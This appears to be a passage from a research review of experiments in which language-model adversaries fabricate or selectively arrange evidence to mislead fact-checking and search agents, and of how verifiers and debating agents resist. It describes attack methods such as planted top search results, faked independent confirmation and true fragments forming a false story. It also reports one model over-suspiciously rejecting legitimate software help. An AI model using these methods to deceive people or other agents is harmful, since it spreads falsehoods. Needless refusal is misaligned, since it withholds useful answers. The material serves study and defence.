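Two experts in misinformation also rated 200 pieces of evidence for credibility. The average was 3.79 out of 5, and 89.5 per cent of the ratings were at least 3, which the researchers counted as credible. The researchers asked the experts to avoid search engines, so the ratings show that the evidence looks credible to an informed reader, not that it would pass a fact-check. In the eclipse example, the revised evidence cites a segment on a named Chilean broadcaster, and a fact-checker could try to find that segment.

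### Were the models wrong to believe it?

The models in MISBELIEF couldn't search either, so they had only their own knowledge and the evidence they were given. It can be reasonable to believe a claim more after seeing apparently good evidence for it.

Suppose a model assigns a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, then reads a type of report that exists for 60 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. Such a report is 12 times as likely if the claim is true, so the model should raise its estimate to about 57 per cent, even if this particular report is a forgery. If forgery raises the share of false claims with such reports to 60 per cent, the report is not evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. The right response therefore depends on how common forgery is, and Wan and colleagues gave the models no information about that.

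This defence is strongest for the hard claims, which a model often can't rule out from memory, and much weaker for the easy ones. The easy claims were meant to be falsehoods that an average reader would quickly recognise, yet GPT-5 rated 37 per cent of them at 4 or 5 after three rounds of revision, compared with 0.4 per cent without evidence.

Comparing genuine evidence with a forgery in the same format can show whether models respond to the content of evidence or to its appearance. MISBELIEF doesn't do this, but Aggarwal did for market forecasts. Twelve models could predict whether a share price would rise over ten trading days, search for more information, or decline to answer because nobody can know. They made a prediction in 24.5 per cent of cases without data, 37.6 per cent with real market data and 36.8 per cent with entirely invented data. Real data help little with such a forecast,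 so the models should have declined either way. The professional look of the data apparently made them more likely to answer.

All the models in MISBELIEF date from 2025 or earlier. Later models still accept false claims, though they were tested differently. When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 alone, the models accepted 0.2 to 2.6 per cent of the invented claims. After ten rounds in a network with one adversary, they accepted 35.1 to 50.4 per cent, averaged over the three network layouts. The four Qwen models accepted 85.0 to 94.5 per cent, so the newer models resisted much better but were still very vulnerable.

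Access to a reliable check may matter more than the age of the model. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that looked up the correct colour code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code in the 96 trials where it could have. But the tool was always right, and the instructions differed from those in the other runs. Real search is less dependable. In Shah and Ozgur's *Synthetic Web*, agents could search as much as they liked, and a single planted article still misled them.

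### A warning about intent

Wan and colleagues also propose a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding. An additional model, the analyst, reads the claim and its evidence, explains how the evidence could change people's minds, and writes a warning. The model under test reads this analysis before the evidence. They reason that a forgery may be hard to disprove even when its purpose is obvious.

With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's average rating of hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. It fell only to 3.37 when GPT-5 was its own analyst, and to 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have helped it recognise the pattern. A defender who doesn't know which model the adversary uses can probably expect results closer to those with the other two analysts.

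The more serious problem is that Wan and colleagues told the analyst to warn about any evidence that implies the claim is true, which includes good evidence for true claims. They argue that intent is easy to detect because GPT-5 recognised about 99 per cent of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, but evidence can support a claim without being intended to deceive. A genuine inspection certificate supports the claim that a bridge is safe, and an analyst with these instructions should warn about it too.

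Wan and colleagues tested the defence only on false claims, so the lower ratings could come from better judgement or from distrust of all evidence. Running the same analyst on true claims with genuine evidence would distinguish between these explanations.

### What it costs to check a fabrication

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the problem from the checker's side. It asked seven models to write misleading articles on 60 topics, using seven methods of eliciting them. With each method, each model had to write two articles per topic, one invented from scratch and one that rewrote a true article so that it misled. This made 5,880 requests, some of which the models refused.

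A language model then scored each article on five qualities: how many checkable claims it contains, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources appear, how closely it resembles real journalism, and how much work it would take to verify. These scores are impressions, since the two people whose ratings calibrated the model read only the text and could not search.

The researchers also used an agent with web search to check the articles. On average, articles that looked laborious to verify did contain more claims for which the agent found too little evidence. The sources' apparent credibility had almost no relation to whether the claims held up when checked. The invented articles often combined real institutions with people who do not exist, so confirming only that an institution exists does little to verify an article.

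Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for articles by Grok 4.1 Fast. It varied mostly because the models' writing costs differed, since the average cost of checking stayed between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article.

The headline score is harder to interpret because it multiplies difficulty by the model's willingness to cooperate:

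VEX score = share of valid outputs × share of non-refusals × average of the five qualities

All terms run from 0 to 1. The method whose invented articles took the most work to verify scored only 0.28 overall, because models often refused. The top-scoring method got 0.69 with articles that took less work to verify. Refusals do little to hinder an adversary that can try again, so the refusal rate and the difficulty of verifying the resulting articles are more useful reported separately than combined in one score.

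### Choosing claims that a model gets wrong

MISBELIEF keeps the claim fixed and improves the evidence. An adversary could also look for claims that a particular model is bad at judging. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a test that searches for such claims automatically.

One agent lists fact-checking situations, another writes test items for them, and a third checks the quality of the items. The model under test gives a verdict and a justification, and an evaluator grades them together from 1 to 10. Another agent reads past answers and writes new items to expose weaknesses. After each pass, the first agent adds new situations based on where the model did worst.

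This borrows from importance sampling, a statistical method that deliberately draws more of the cases that matter and then corrects for having done so:

average failure = mean over p of F(x) = mean over q of [F(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)]

Here F(x) measures how badly the model does on item x, p(x) is how often such an item occurs in the world, and q(x) is how often the test draws it. The ratio p ÷ q reduces the weight of hard items that the test draws too often. Nobody knows these probabilities, so Lin and colleagues leave the ratio out and call the result an upper bound on the model's limitations. This assumes the ratio is below 1 for the items the test draws. Whether or not that holds, the result does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

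Among the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, the share of items graded low ranged from 12.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 57.3 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each model faced different items, so these figures are not directly comparable. The share of low grades fell as the number of probing rounds rose, then levelled off, which is surprising because the method is supposed to get better at finding weaknesses.

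Grading the justification catches verifiers that reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. GPT-4o correctly accepted the claim that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day, but lost marks for converting 35 inches to 91 centimetres instead of 89. Whether that should count as a fact-checking failure is debatable, which is a good reason to report verdict errors and justification errors separately.

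In a multi-agent evaluation, letting the adversary choose its own claims gives a worst-case figure for a verifier's performance. Comparing verifiers also requires testing them all on the same fixed set of claims.

### True fragments and a false story

An adversary can sometimes mislead an agent without fabricating anything. Suppose it truthfully reports that an engineer visited a bridge on Monday, one lane closed on Tuesday, and the school bus took another road on Wednesday. The visit was routine, painters closed the lane, and the bus was avoiding a street market. An agent that reads only the three reports may conclude that the bridge has failed inspection.

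Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, define this case by two conditions. Every fragment must be true, and the fragments together must make the false explanation seem more probable to the reader than the true one:

P(false story | fragments) > P(true story | fragments)

In one study, a team of agents selected true posts from a collection of real social media rumours and arranged them to suggest a false conclusion. On average, eight proprietary models accepted the conclusion in 74.4 per cent of cases and six open models in 70.6 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. Other models then judged the first models' reports and accepted the conclusion in more than 60 per cent of cases. Some of the conclusions came from rumours labelled "unverified" instead of "false", so a few acceptances may not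 have been mistakes.

Many fact-checking systems split a text into separate claims and calculate the share that the evidence supports. The three bridge reports would get a perfect score. *VEX-Bench* shows that a milder version of this problem is common. In true articles that one method had rewritten to be misleading, the agent found support for 82.7 per cent of the claims, compared with about 96 per cent in the originals. A verifier that reported only this share would rate such an article as mostly accurate.

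The obvious fix is to score the conclusion as a separate claim. This is easy for the experimenters, who know what the adversary wants the audience to believe, but a verifier has to work out the conclusion for itself. It should get credit for confirming the true fragments and separate credit for pointing out that they don't support the conclusion. The evaluation also needs fragments that lead to a true conclusion, because otherwise a verifier could score perfectly by objecting to every suggestive sequence of facts.

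### Specifying the adversary

Hu and colleagues also show that the adversary's success depends heavily on its design. In a test on one of their six news events, the full team of agents succeeded in 77.0 per cent of cases and a single agent in 26.8 per cent, so a paper that mentions only "an adversary" leaves unclear how strong it was.

The most important detail is how much information the adversary has about the verifier. The adversary may have none, be told that a verifier exists, see the verifier's past verdicts, or be able to test drafts on a copy of it. Access to a copy makes the test much harder for the verifier, because the adversary can discard any draft the verifier would catch.

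The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If an adversary makes 20 attempts against a verifier that stops 95 per cent of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent. Researchers should therefore state whether they measure success per attempt or per campaign.

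The adversary's budget includes its model, its tools, the number of agents and messages, and the money spent. Evaluations should report the verifier's budget too. At the average costs in *VEX-Bench*, checking one article costs about as much as producing 12 false ones. More resources don't always help the adversary much, though. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of adversaries from one to five, with five other agents in the network, acceptance rose only from 84.4 to 88.5 per cent, because one adversary had already persuaded almost every agent it could.

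An adaptive adversary changes its approach after seeing how others respond. This is more realistic than a fixed set of forgeries, but each verifier faces a different attack. It makes sense to use the fixed set to compare verifiers and the adaptive adversary to find out how each one fails. The main published designs differ on all these points.

| Experiment | Can the adversary see how its targets react? | Attempts | Resources |
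|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | No, it revises only for its own reviewer | Up to five rounds of revision | GPT-4.1 in three roles, three pieces of evidence per claim |
| Hu and colleagues | No, one member of the team stands in for the target | Repeated revision until that member approves | Three planning agents and several posting accounts |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes, it reads its neighbours' messages every round | One message and one article per round | One agent in the main experiments |

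Researchers also need to record how often the adversary refuses. When Huang and colleagues simply asked models to invent a misleading article, the models refused in about 68 per cent of cases. If an evaluation counts these refusals as failed attacks, it credits the verifier with resisting claims that the adversary never made.

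## The verifier: searching, checking sources and weighing planted evidence

A verifier starts from a claim chosen by someone else, who may also have planted documents to support it. Most published systems follow similar steps. They split the claim into questions, search, open the results, assess their sources, weigh conflicting evidence, and give a verdict with reasons. Even a small model can do this fairly well if software leads it through the steps one at a time. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that plans its queries, searches the live web, summarises and combines what it finds, searches again and then decides. With a model of only 4 billion parameters, it reached 76.4 per cent accuracy on AVeriTeC, ahead of earlier systems built on much larger models.

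### From the claim to the verdict

A verifier that receives the claim that the bridge has failed inspection, along with the made-up engineer's report, can split the claim into questions such as whether an inspection took place, who carried it out, what they found and whether a later inspection replaced it. These questions can expose a weakness that a search for the whole claim would miss. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter in which the actor Sean Connery supposedly refused to appear in an Apple commercial. A checker that asks what kind of source first published the letter finds that it was a satirical website. The paper also shows that planted evidence can mislead checkers that split claims, and that existing defences did little to prevent this.

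Splitting a claim into questions fails when the list leaves out the question that matters. A verifier might confirm that the bridge exists, that the authority inspects it every year and that the engineer's firm is real, but never ask what the latest inspection found.

Searching for the claim itself, which is the obvious query, favours the adversary, because "bridge failed inspection" matches the forged report better than it matches a register entry that reads "condition satisfactory". A careful verifier also searches for what it would expect to find if the claim were false, and continues searching after the first result that seems to answer the question. Later experiments show that agents often stop at that result.

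Search results usually show only a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet, so the verifier must open the page to see the rest. In one large test with real search results, about 30 per cent of the genuine results offered only the snippet because of paywalls and sites that block automated access. If the verifier can't open a register, it should report that, because failing to open a register is different from opening it and finding no entry.

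Judging a source's origin means asking who published it, how the publisher could know what it claims, and whether anyone else can confirm it. For the engineer's report, the verifier should search for both the engineer and the firm.

Next, the verifier has to decide whether its sources conflict. A register entry from March that records a pass and a report from June that describes a failure could both be true. A verifier that always prefers the official source will reject every true warning until the authority updates its register, while the adversary can fool one that always prefers the newest source by putting a recent date on the forgery.

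Finally, the verdict should distinguish a refuted claim from one the verifier couldn't settle, and its reasons should name documents the verifier opened. Asking a model to review its own verdict is a weak safeguard. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), planted pages misled models that were answering questions about consumer technology. The models gave these answers an average credibility rating of 0.61 out of 1, while another model, which saw only the question and the answer, gave them 0.30.

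### Five copies and five reports

How much a second document adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose the verifier gives the bridge claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 9, and suppose a report of failure is three times as likely to appear if the bridge really has failed. The odds then change as follows:

odds after = odds before × 3ᵏ

Here k is the number of independent reports. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25 per cent chance. Reports from five engineers who each examined the bridge without knowing what the others had found would raise them to 243 to 9, or 96 per cent. Five copies of one engineer's report count as one report, so the chance stays at 25 per cent.

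Reports with different wording aren't necessarily independent. If five newspapers interview the same engineer, they publish five articles based on one observation. The formula requires independent reports, meaning that once we know the true condition of the bridge, learning that one engineer was mistaken doesn't help us predict whether the others were. Five reports from one adversary aren't independent, however different they look. If the adversary would have written them whatever the condition of the bridge, they shouldn't change the odds.

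Chen and colleagues tested whether agents can tell repetition from independent confirmation. They put fabricated pages among real search results for 44 questions that asked for a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology, and counted how often the agent recommended what the adversary was promoting. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one official-looking page up to three times made almost no difference. But the model treated pages that seemed to come from unrelated sources as independent confirmation, and made the adversary's recommendation in 39 per cent of cases with one such page, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three.

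Across all the attacks, the adversary's success rate was highest with Gemini 3 Flash, at 31.4 per cent. It was 0.8 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. More searching did not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 searches per case, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 and still endorsed the adversary's choice 9.1 per cent of the time.

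A model can also have an attack success rate of zero because it is too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked two models which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program, in ten situations with no planted pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether. GPT-5.4-mini answered well in all ten, but when planted pages promoted an invented add-on, it recommended installing that add-on every time. Claude made no such false rejections in 11 trials with other software, so its suspicion may have been specific to OpenClaw.

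### Synthetic Web: one false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur's experiment shows most clearly how little planted evidence it can take to mislead a searching agent. They used GPT-5 to generate four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites, including news sites, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites. For each topic, GPT-5 wrote a set of facts, articles that reported them from different points of view, and specific false claims. About 43 per cent of the sites were designed to have low credibility. A site's credibility was unrelated to how often it published, so an agent couldn't simply trust the busiest sites.

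The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without searching. They put each question to GPT-5 four times without tools and dropped it if the model was right at least twice, which left 587 questions. This precaution matters even for recent agents. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an established test, mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. They did far worse when they had to find answers they didn't already have.

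Each agent had up to 100 rounds to run searches, which returned ten results each, and read any article in full. It answered every question ten times with ordinary results and ten times with one false article at the top of its first search results. Everything else stayed the same.

One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. Four articles on different sites give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites a compliance review that doesn't exist and dismisses the lower figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

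| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two models couldn't do the task in either condition, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of planted evidence. GPT-5 hardly searched more with the false article than with ordinary results, making 6.61 tool calls per question compared with 6.45. Yet the article contradicted several other sources that GPT-5 had already found or would have found by searching further.

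People did far better with the same search tool, answering 98 per cent of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93 per cent with the false article. But this check covered only 50 questions from one world, so sampling error alone could put the true figure for the second condition anywhere from about 82 to 97 per cent. The published description of the scoring must also be incomplete, because 93 per cent of 50 is 46.5, which is not a whole number of questions. Each question came up in both conditions, with other questions in between, so anyone who answered it twice may have remembered their first answer. The result is still good enough for Shah and Ozgur's purpose, which is only to show that the questions are answerable.

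They also describe their prompt as plain, without special training in source criticism, but it tells the agent to be sceptical, warns that articles may contain fabrications and recommends cross-referencing. A general warning was therefore not enough to protect these models, though we can't tell whether it helped at all, because no version of the prompt omitted it.

It is less clear that the top position caused the damage. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents rely too heavily on the first result, but they never placed the false article anywhere else. The fall in accuracy could come from the position, the article's confident and specific answer, or both. Chen and colleagues varied the position with Gemini 3 Flash, using three planted pages, and found no significant effect. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) controls for position by shuffling the ten saved articles it gives agents for each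 question and repetition, while keeping the order the same for every model it compares.

### What newer models do

All six models tested in Synthetic Web date from 2025 or earlier. The closest newer test is *DRNOISE* (2026), which has 100 research tasks with invented business records. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, but two separate sets of records each lead to it. The researchers ran every task once with only these records and once with an added document, such as a short trade review, that names the wrong supplier. They didn't force the document to the top of the search results.

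Adding one document with a planted answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7 to 15.7 per cent, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3 to 26.0 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7 to 1.0. These figures mix deception with other errors, so *DRNOISE* also reports how often a model switched to the planted answer on tasks it had got right without the extra document. GPT-5.4 switched on 80.4 per cent of these tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 72.6 per cent. Newer models are therefore much better at the research itself, but an adversary can still undo most of that improvement with one document.

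GPT-5.4 also searched less when the false document was present, 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1. In all 100 of these runs, it found at least one record that supported the truth, but it found a complete set in only 16, compared with 45 when the document was absent.

| Condition for GPT-5.4 | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Records only | 81 |
| False document added | 12 |
| False document, with a general instruction to verify | 28 |
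| False document, with instructions to check summaries against records | 64 to 67 |
| False document, with a true report that gives the answer directly | 63 |
| False document, with all the records supplied and no searching | 91 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.4 can usually weigh the evidence once it has all of it, so most of the failures seem to start with the search, when the agent finds a ready-made answer and stops. But in two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even though it had already received records that refuted it.

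Specific instructions helped much more than a general one, but they were written with this trick in mind. In the main test, every document that states an answer outright is false, so an instruction to distrust summaries can only improve the score. In ordinary research, most summaries are roughly right, so an agent that rebuilt each one from the records would waste a lot of effort.

An adversary apparently needs to make a false document look like an ordinary source, but gains little by making it look official. Of the tasks it had previously got right, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 54.3 per cent when the document was a hesitant, anonymous forum post, 84.0 per cent when it was a trade review, and 82.7 per cent when it was an official-looking audit report.

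The agents in both experiments had to answer a question. A verifier has to check a claim, which may be easier. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) kept only misleading documents that five models with web search all recognised as misleading when asked to check them, 5,933 in total. Because of this selection, the figure is not a detection rate, but an agent that adopts a falsehood from the collection is missing something that models can detect when asked to check.

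Searches can also go wrong without an adversary. *SealQA* collects questions for which ordinary web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, and GPT-5 with tools answered at most 43.2 per cent of the hardest set correctly.

### How much planted evidence it takes

Synthetic Web and *DRNOISE* compare no false documents with one. A dose-response curve, a tool borrowed from the study of drugs, shows what happens in between. The dose here is the share of the documents an agent receives that are false, and the response is the share of agents that accept the false claim. Subtracting the rate at zero dose leaves the effect of the planted evidence:

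effect at dose d = A(d) − A(0)

The shape of the curve depends on how the agent uses its sources. For example, if all the false documents give the same answer, an agent that accepts the first document it opens will have a different curve from one that opens five and follows the majority.

| Share of documents that are false | Deceived after one document | Deceived after five documents |
|---|---|---|
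| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

Reading more documents protects the agent when a minority of them are false, but harms it once most are. A verifier that counts documents can therefore look safe in a test with little planted evidence, then fail suddenly when an adversary publishes more false documents.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search tool with a language model that writes one new document for every query. The experimenters separately choose the chances that each document looks trustworthy, is relevant and is accurate. Trustworthiness here covers only appearances, such as the style and the web address, so a document from a notorious fake-news site can still be accurate. They set one of these properties to 0, 50 or 100 per cent and kept the other two at 100. Twelve systems answered 200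 questions from each of two collections in all seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

Three people checked a sample of 50 generated documents. Their judgements matched the intended trustworthiness 96.4 per cent of the time and the intended accuracy 85.5 per cent of the time. Most of the mismatches were documents meant to be accurate that the people judged to contain errors, so even the zero dose probably included a little false information.

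Making sources look untrustworthy had little effect on several systems. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter search agent, was correct 80.2 per cent of the time when all the sources looked trustworthy and 79.0 per cent when none did. The documents were accurate, so this isn't a failure in itself, but an agent that ignores appearances has no protection when a disreputable site publishes something false. GPT-5-mini reacted more strongly. At its highest reasoning setting, it used up its limit of 100 searches in 62.7 per cent of runs when every source looked untrustworthy and in 32.0 per cent when none did.

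Irrelevant documents led to more wrong answers, and false ones usually led to even more. The following shares of confident wrong answers form a rough dose-response curve.

| System | No false documents | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 19.5% | 49.0% | 89.5% |
| DR-Tulu | 28.4% | 38.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 12.0% | 17.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.2% |

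Search-R1 almost always gave the answer its sources supported, while GPT-5-mini gave few wrong answers even when everything it read was false. With reasoning set to high, however, GPT-5-mini avoided wrong answers largely by not answering. With only false documents, it was correct in 24.2 per cent of runs and reached its search limit in 63.5 per cent.

Three doses are too few to show the shape of a curve. The two imaginary agents above would be deceived equally often at 0, 50 and 100 per cent, and would differ only at doses in between. The accurate documents in DeepStress also all drew on the same evidence, while the false ones didn't have to agree with one another, so an agent could find the truth by looking for the answer that kept recurring. A coordinated adversary could remove that clue by repeating one falsehood, so these figures probably underestimate what it could do at the same dose.

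A model's prior knowledge also distorts the curve. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning answered correctly 60 per cent of the time even though every document it received was false. It scored 66 per cent without searching, so most of its apparent resistance could have come from what it already knew. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are much harder to answer from memory, average accuracy across all systems was 0.3 per cent.

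Rousseau and colleagues propose a score that rewards agents for declining to answer when the evidence is poor. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Declining to answer or running out of searches earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that looked trustworthy multiplied by the share that were relevant and the share that were accurate. When document quality fell from the highest level to the lowest, GPT-5-nano at medium reasoning went from 83 to 41 per cent correct, but its score stayed at about 0.83. Search-R1's score fell from 0.80 to 0.37.

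The idea is sensible, but agents that never finish can still score well. GPT-5-mini at high reasoning scored 0.96 at the lowest quality, though 27 per cent of its answers were correct. When others are waiting for a verifier, a clear statement that the evidence is insufficient is much more useful than 100 searches and no reply, so an evaluation should report the two outcomes separately.

### Filters that throw away good evidence

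Removing suspicious documents before the verifier weighs them is difficult because planted claims and genuine updates look alike, since both contradict older sources. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2015 medical guideline that recommends 50 milligrams of a drug and a 2026 guideline that recommends 100. The newer figure could be a revision or a forgery, and the passages may not contain enough information to tell which.

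Their method classifies each conflict as a genuine change, a planted claim on either side, or unresolved. It looks for a specific event that explains the change, such as a dated revision, and checks whether the support for each figure is varied and fits the surrounding facts. If no explanation is clearly best, it keeps both figures in view and notes that they conflict. Passages classified as planted go into a separate block, where they can still be inspected.

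Nie and colleagues measure the harm done by filtering as the share of questions for which a method removes at least one piece of evidence that it should have kept. This share was 5.9 per cent for their method and 8.1 per cent for the best alternative. When they removed the option of leaving a conflict unresolved, their method's share rose to 12.1 per cent, and the adversary's success rate rose from 12.8 to 15.9 per cent. But the full method's caution meant that it answered fewer questions, 82.7 per cent compared with 89.8 per cent for the best alternative.

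Half of the 2,400 test conflicts contained a planted claim, a far higher share than most verifiers will encounter. If 20 documents in 1,000 are planted, a filter that removes 80 per cent of planted documents and only 5 per cent of genuine ones will discard 16 planted documents and 49 genuine ones. About three quarters of the discarded documents are then genuine. An evaluation should therefore run the filter on a realistic mixture and report how many documents of each kind it removes.

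This kind of filter cannot help if the search returns only a consistent false story. Nie and colleagues report such cases separately because nothing in the retrieved passages could reveal the truth. Even when a true alternative was present, their method mistook 16.0 per cent of planted claims for genuine updates under the strongest coordinated attack. The best of the other methods mistook 31.2 per cent.

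### Checking claims outside the laboratory

Professional fact-checkers face claims that are only hours old and have little evidence for or against them. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested a system called RealTiCheck on such claims. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and the researchers compared the system's verdicts with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

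RealTiCheck searches for news about a claim, judges whether each piece of evidence supports it, and labels the claim "supported" if the supporting share exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 75 per cent, the professional fact-checkers agreed with 88 per cent of its "supported" verdicts. A threshold of 25 per cent gave a better balance between avoiding wrong "supported" verdicts and finding all the supported claims. Its F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83. The score was 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of the apparent errors concern claims on which the fact-checkers themselves disagreed.

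Arya and colleagues also found that a majority vote among the pieces of evidence was often worse than a well-chosen threshold. But a low threshold is risky if someone is planting evidence. If a system counts documents without tracing their origin, three copies of the engineer's report among ten results are enough to pass a threshold of 25 per cent. The 174 claims test the system on fresh news but don't test how it would cope with an adversary that targets it.

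In their tests on existing datasets, filtering raised the system's overall score by 5.9 per cent when it used only mainstream news, 14.7 per cent when it used only relevant documents, and 19.1 per cent with both filters. But the right filter depends on the claim, since a verifier that read only mainstream news would never open the bridge register.

The verifier might not be able to open the register in any case. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that writes corrections to election rumours for Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users propose and rate notes on misleading posts. The bot uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before submitting it. State and local government websites often block automated access, as do social networks, where officials may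 post their only explanation of an incident. When the bot is blocked, it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

Such delays are a problem because rumours spread before anyone has established the facts. Someone who knows about the incident has to investigate, and on election day the officials who could do so are busy running the election. Laboratory tests leave most of this out. In Synthetic Web, the agent can open every article and the truth is available from the start. A fairer test of a verifier would make some authoritative pages unreadable and let others appear several rounds after the false claim.

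DiResta also found that a correct note may never reach readers. X publishes a note only if enough raters with differing perspectives find it helpful. When rumours spread that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, the Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed them, and fact-checkers quickly wrote up the story. People and AI systems submitted notes, but raters didn't agree enough on any of them for X to publish it.

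## Discussion: whether agents correct a false claim or spread it

When agents discuss a claim, those with the right answer may correct the others or be persuaded by them. Two experiments from 2026 measured which happens. Becker and colleagues gave some members of an honest group a false passage to read, while Yan and colleagues had one agent lie about something it had seen. No agent in either experiment could search for evidence, so the results concern what a group can do with the information it already has.

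### Three honest agents and a false passage

To build a collection called MINT, Becker and colleagues took 1,142 questions from three existing tests and had Llama-3.3-70B write passages for each question that pointed to a wrong answer. WinoGrande asks which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, ETHICS asks whether most people would consider an action ethical, and Complex Web Questions asks for facts that take several steps to work out. Some of the passages are very mild. One question asks which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855, and the answer is Cambodia. A false passage for it says only that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, and that this leads travellers to confuse the codes.

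A lone agent that read a false passage about its question lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the test. Irrelevant or empty passages lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, except in one case where an irrelevant passage lowered it by 19. False passages written as rumours, hoaxes or conspiracy theories lowered accuracy about as much as plain false statements, so the researchers used plain false statements in the debates.

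Each debate had three agents running the same model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B). Zero to three of the agents had the passage in their instructions, presented as information they held, with no hint that it might be false. The agents spoke in a fixed order and voted after three turns. A tie led to further turns, up to five in total.

The debates with false passages covered the 395 questions whose passages both judges had confirmed as misleading. On ETHICS, these passages cut a lone agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, while the unconfirmed passages cut it by 14 to 27. The results therefore apply to misinformation that effectively misleads the agent that reads it.

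### Why the comparison needs a silent vote

On ETHICS, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent that had read the passage was right 32.1 per cent of the time. When three agents debated and only one had read it, the group was right 73.1 per cent of the time. Discussion may not explain the improvement, because the two agents that had never seen the passage could have outvoted the third without any debate.

Suppose an agent is right with probability a if it hasn't read the passage and b if it has, and the agents make mistakes independently. The chance that a majority of three is right is then:

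one agent has read the passage: a² + 2a(1 − a)b

two agents have read the passage: b² + 2b(1 − b)a

If an agent is right with probability a = 0.9 without the passage and b = 0.3 after reading it, a majority vote of three agents is right 86.4 per cent of the time when one has read the passage and 46.8 per cent when two have. In the first case, the vote is usually right because the two agents that have not read the passage outnumber the one that has, not because any agent has corrected another. Becker and colleagues call this effect dilution.

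The exposure-matched baseline measures this effect so that it can be subtracted. Here it was a silent majority vote among three separate answers from the same model. The contribution of discussion is then:

debate effect = accuracy of the debate − accuracy of the silent vote at the same exposure

For GPT-OSS-120B on ETHICS, with voting at the end of the debate, the results were as follows.

| Agents that read the passage | Debate | Silent vote | Debate effect |
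|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 86.8% | +2 points |
| One | 73.1% | 84.8% | −12 points |
| Two | 52.6% | 38.6% | +14 points |
| Three | 43.0% | 30.1% | +13 points |

When one agent was misinformed, discussion made the group perform worse, but the group still did far better than a lone agent that had read the passage.

The same pattern held fairly widely. With one misinformed agent, debate never significantly beat the silent vote, and on ETHICS it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting for all three models. With two or three misinformed agents, debate gained up to 24 points under voting. The largest gain was on ETHICS, where GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 20.2 to 44.2 per cent when all three agents were misinformed. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception on WinoGrande, where debate lowered its score by about 7 points even when most agents were misinformed.

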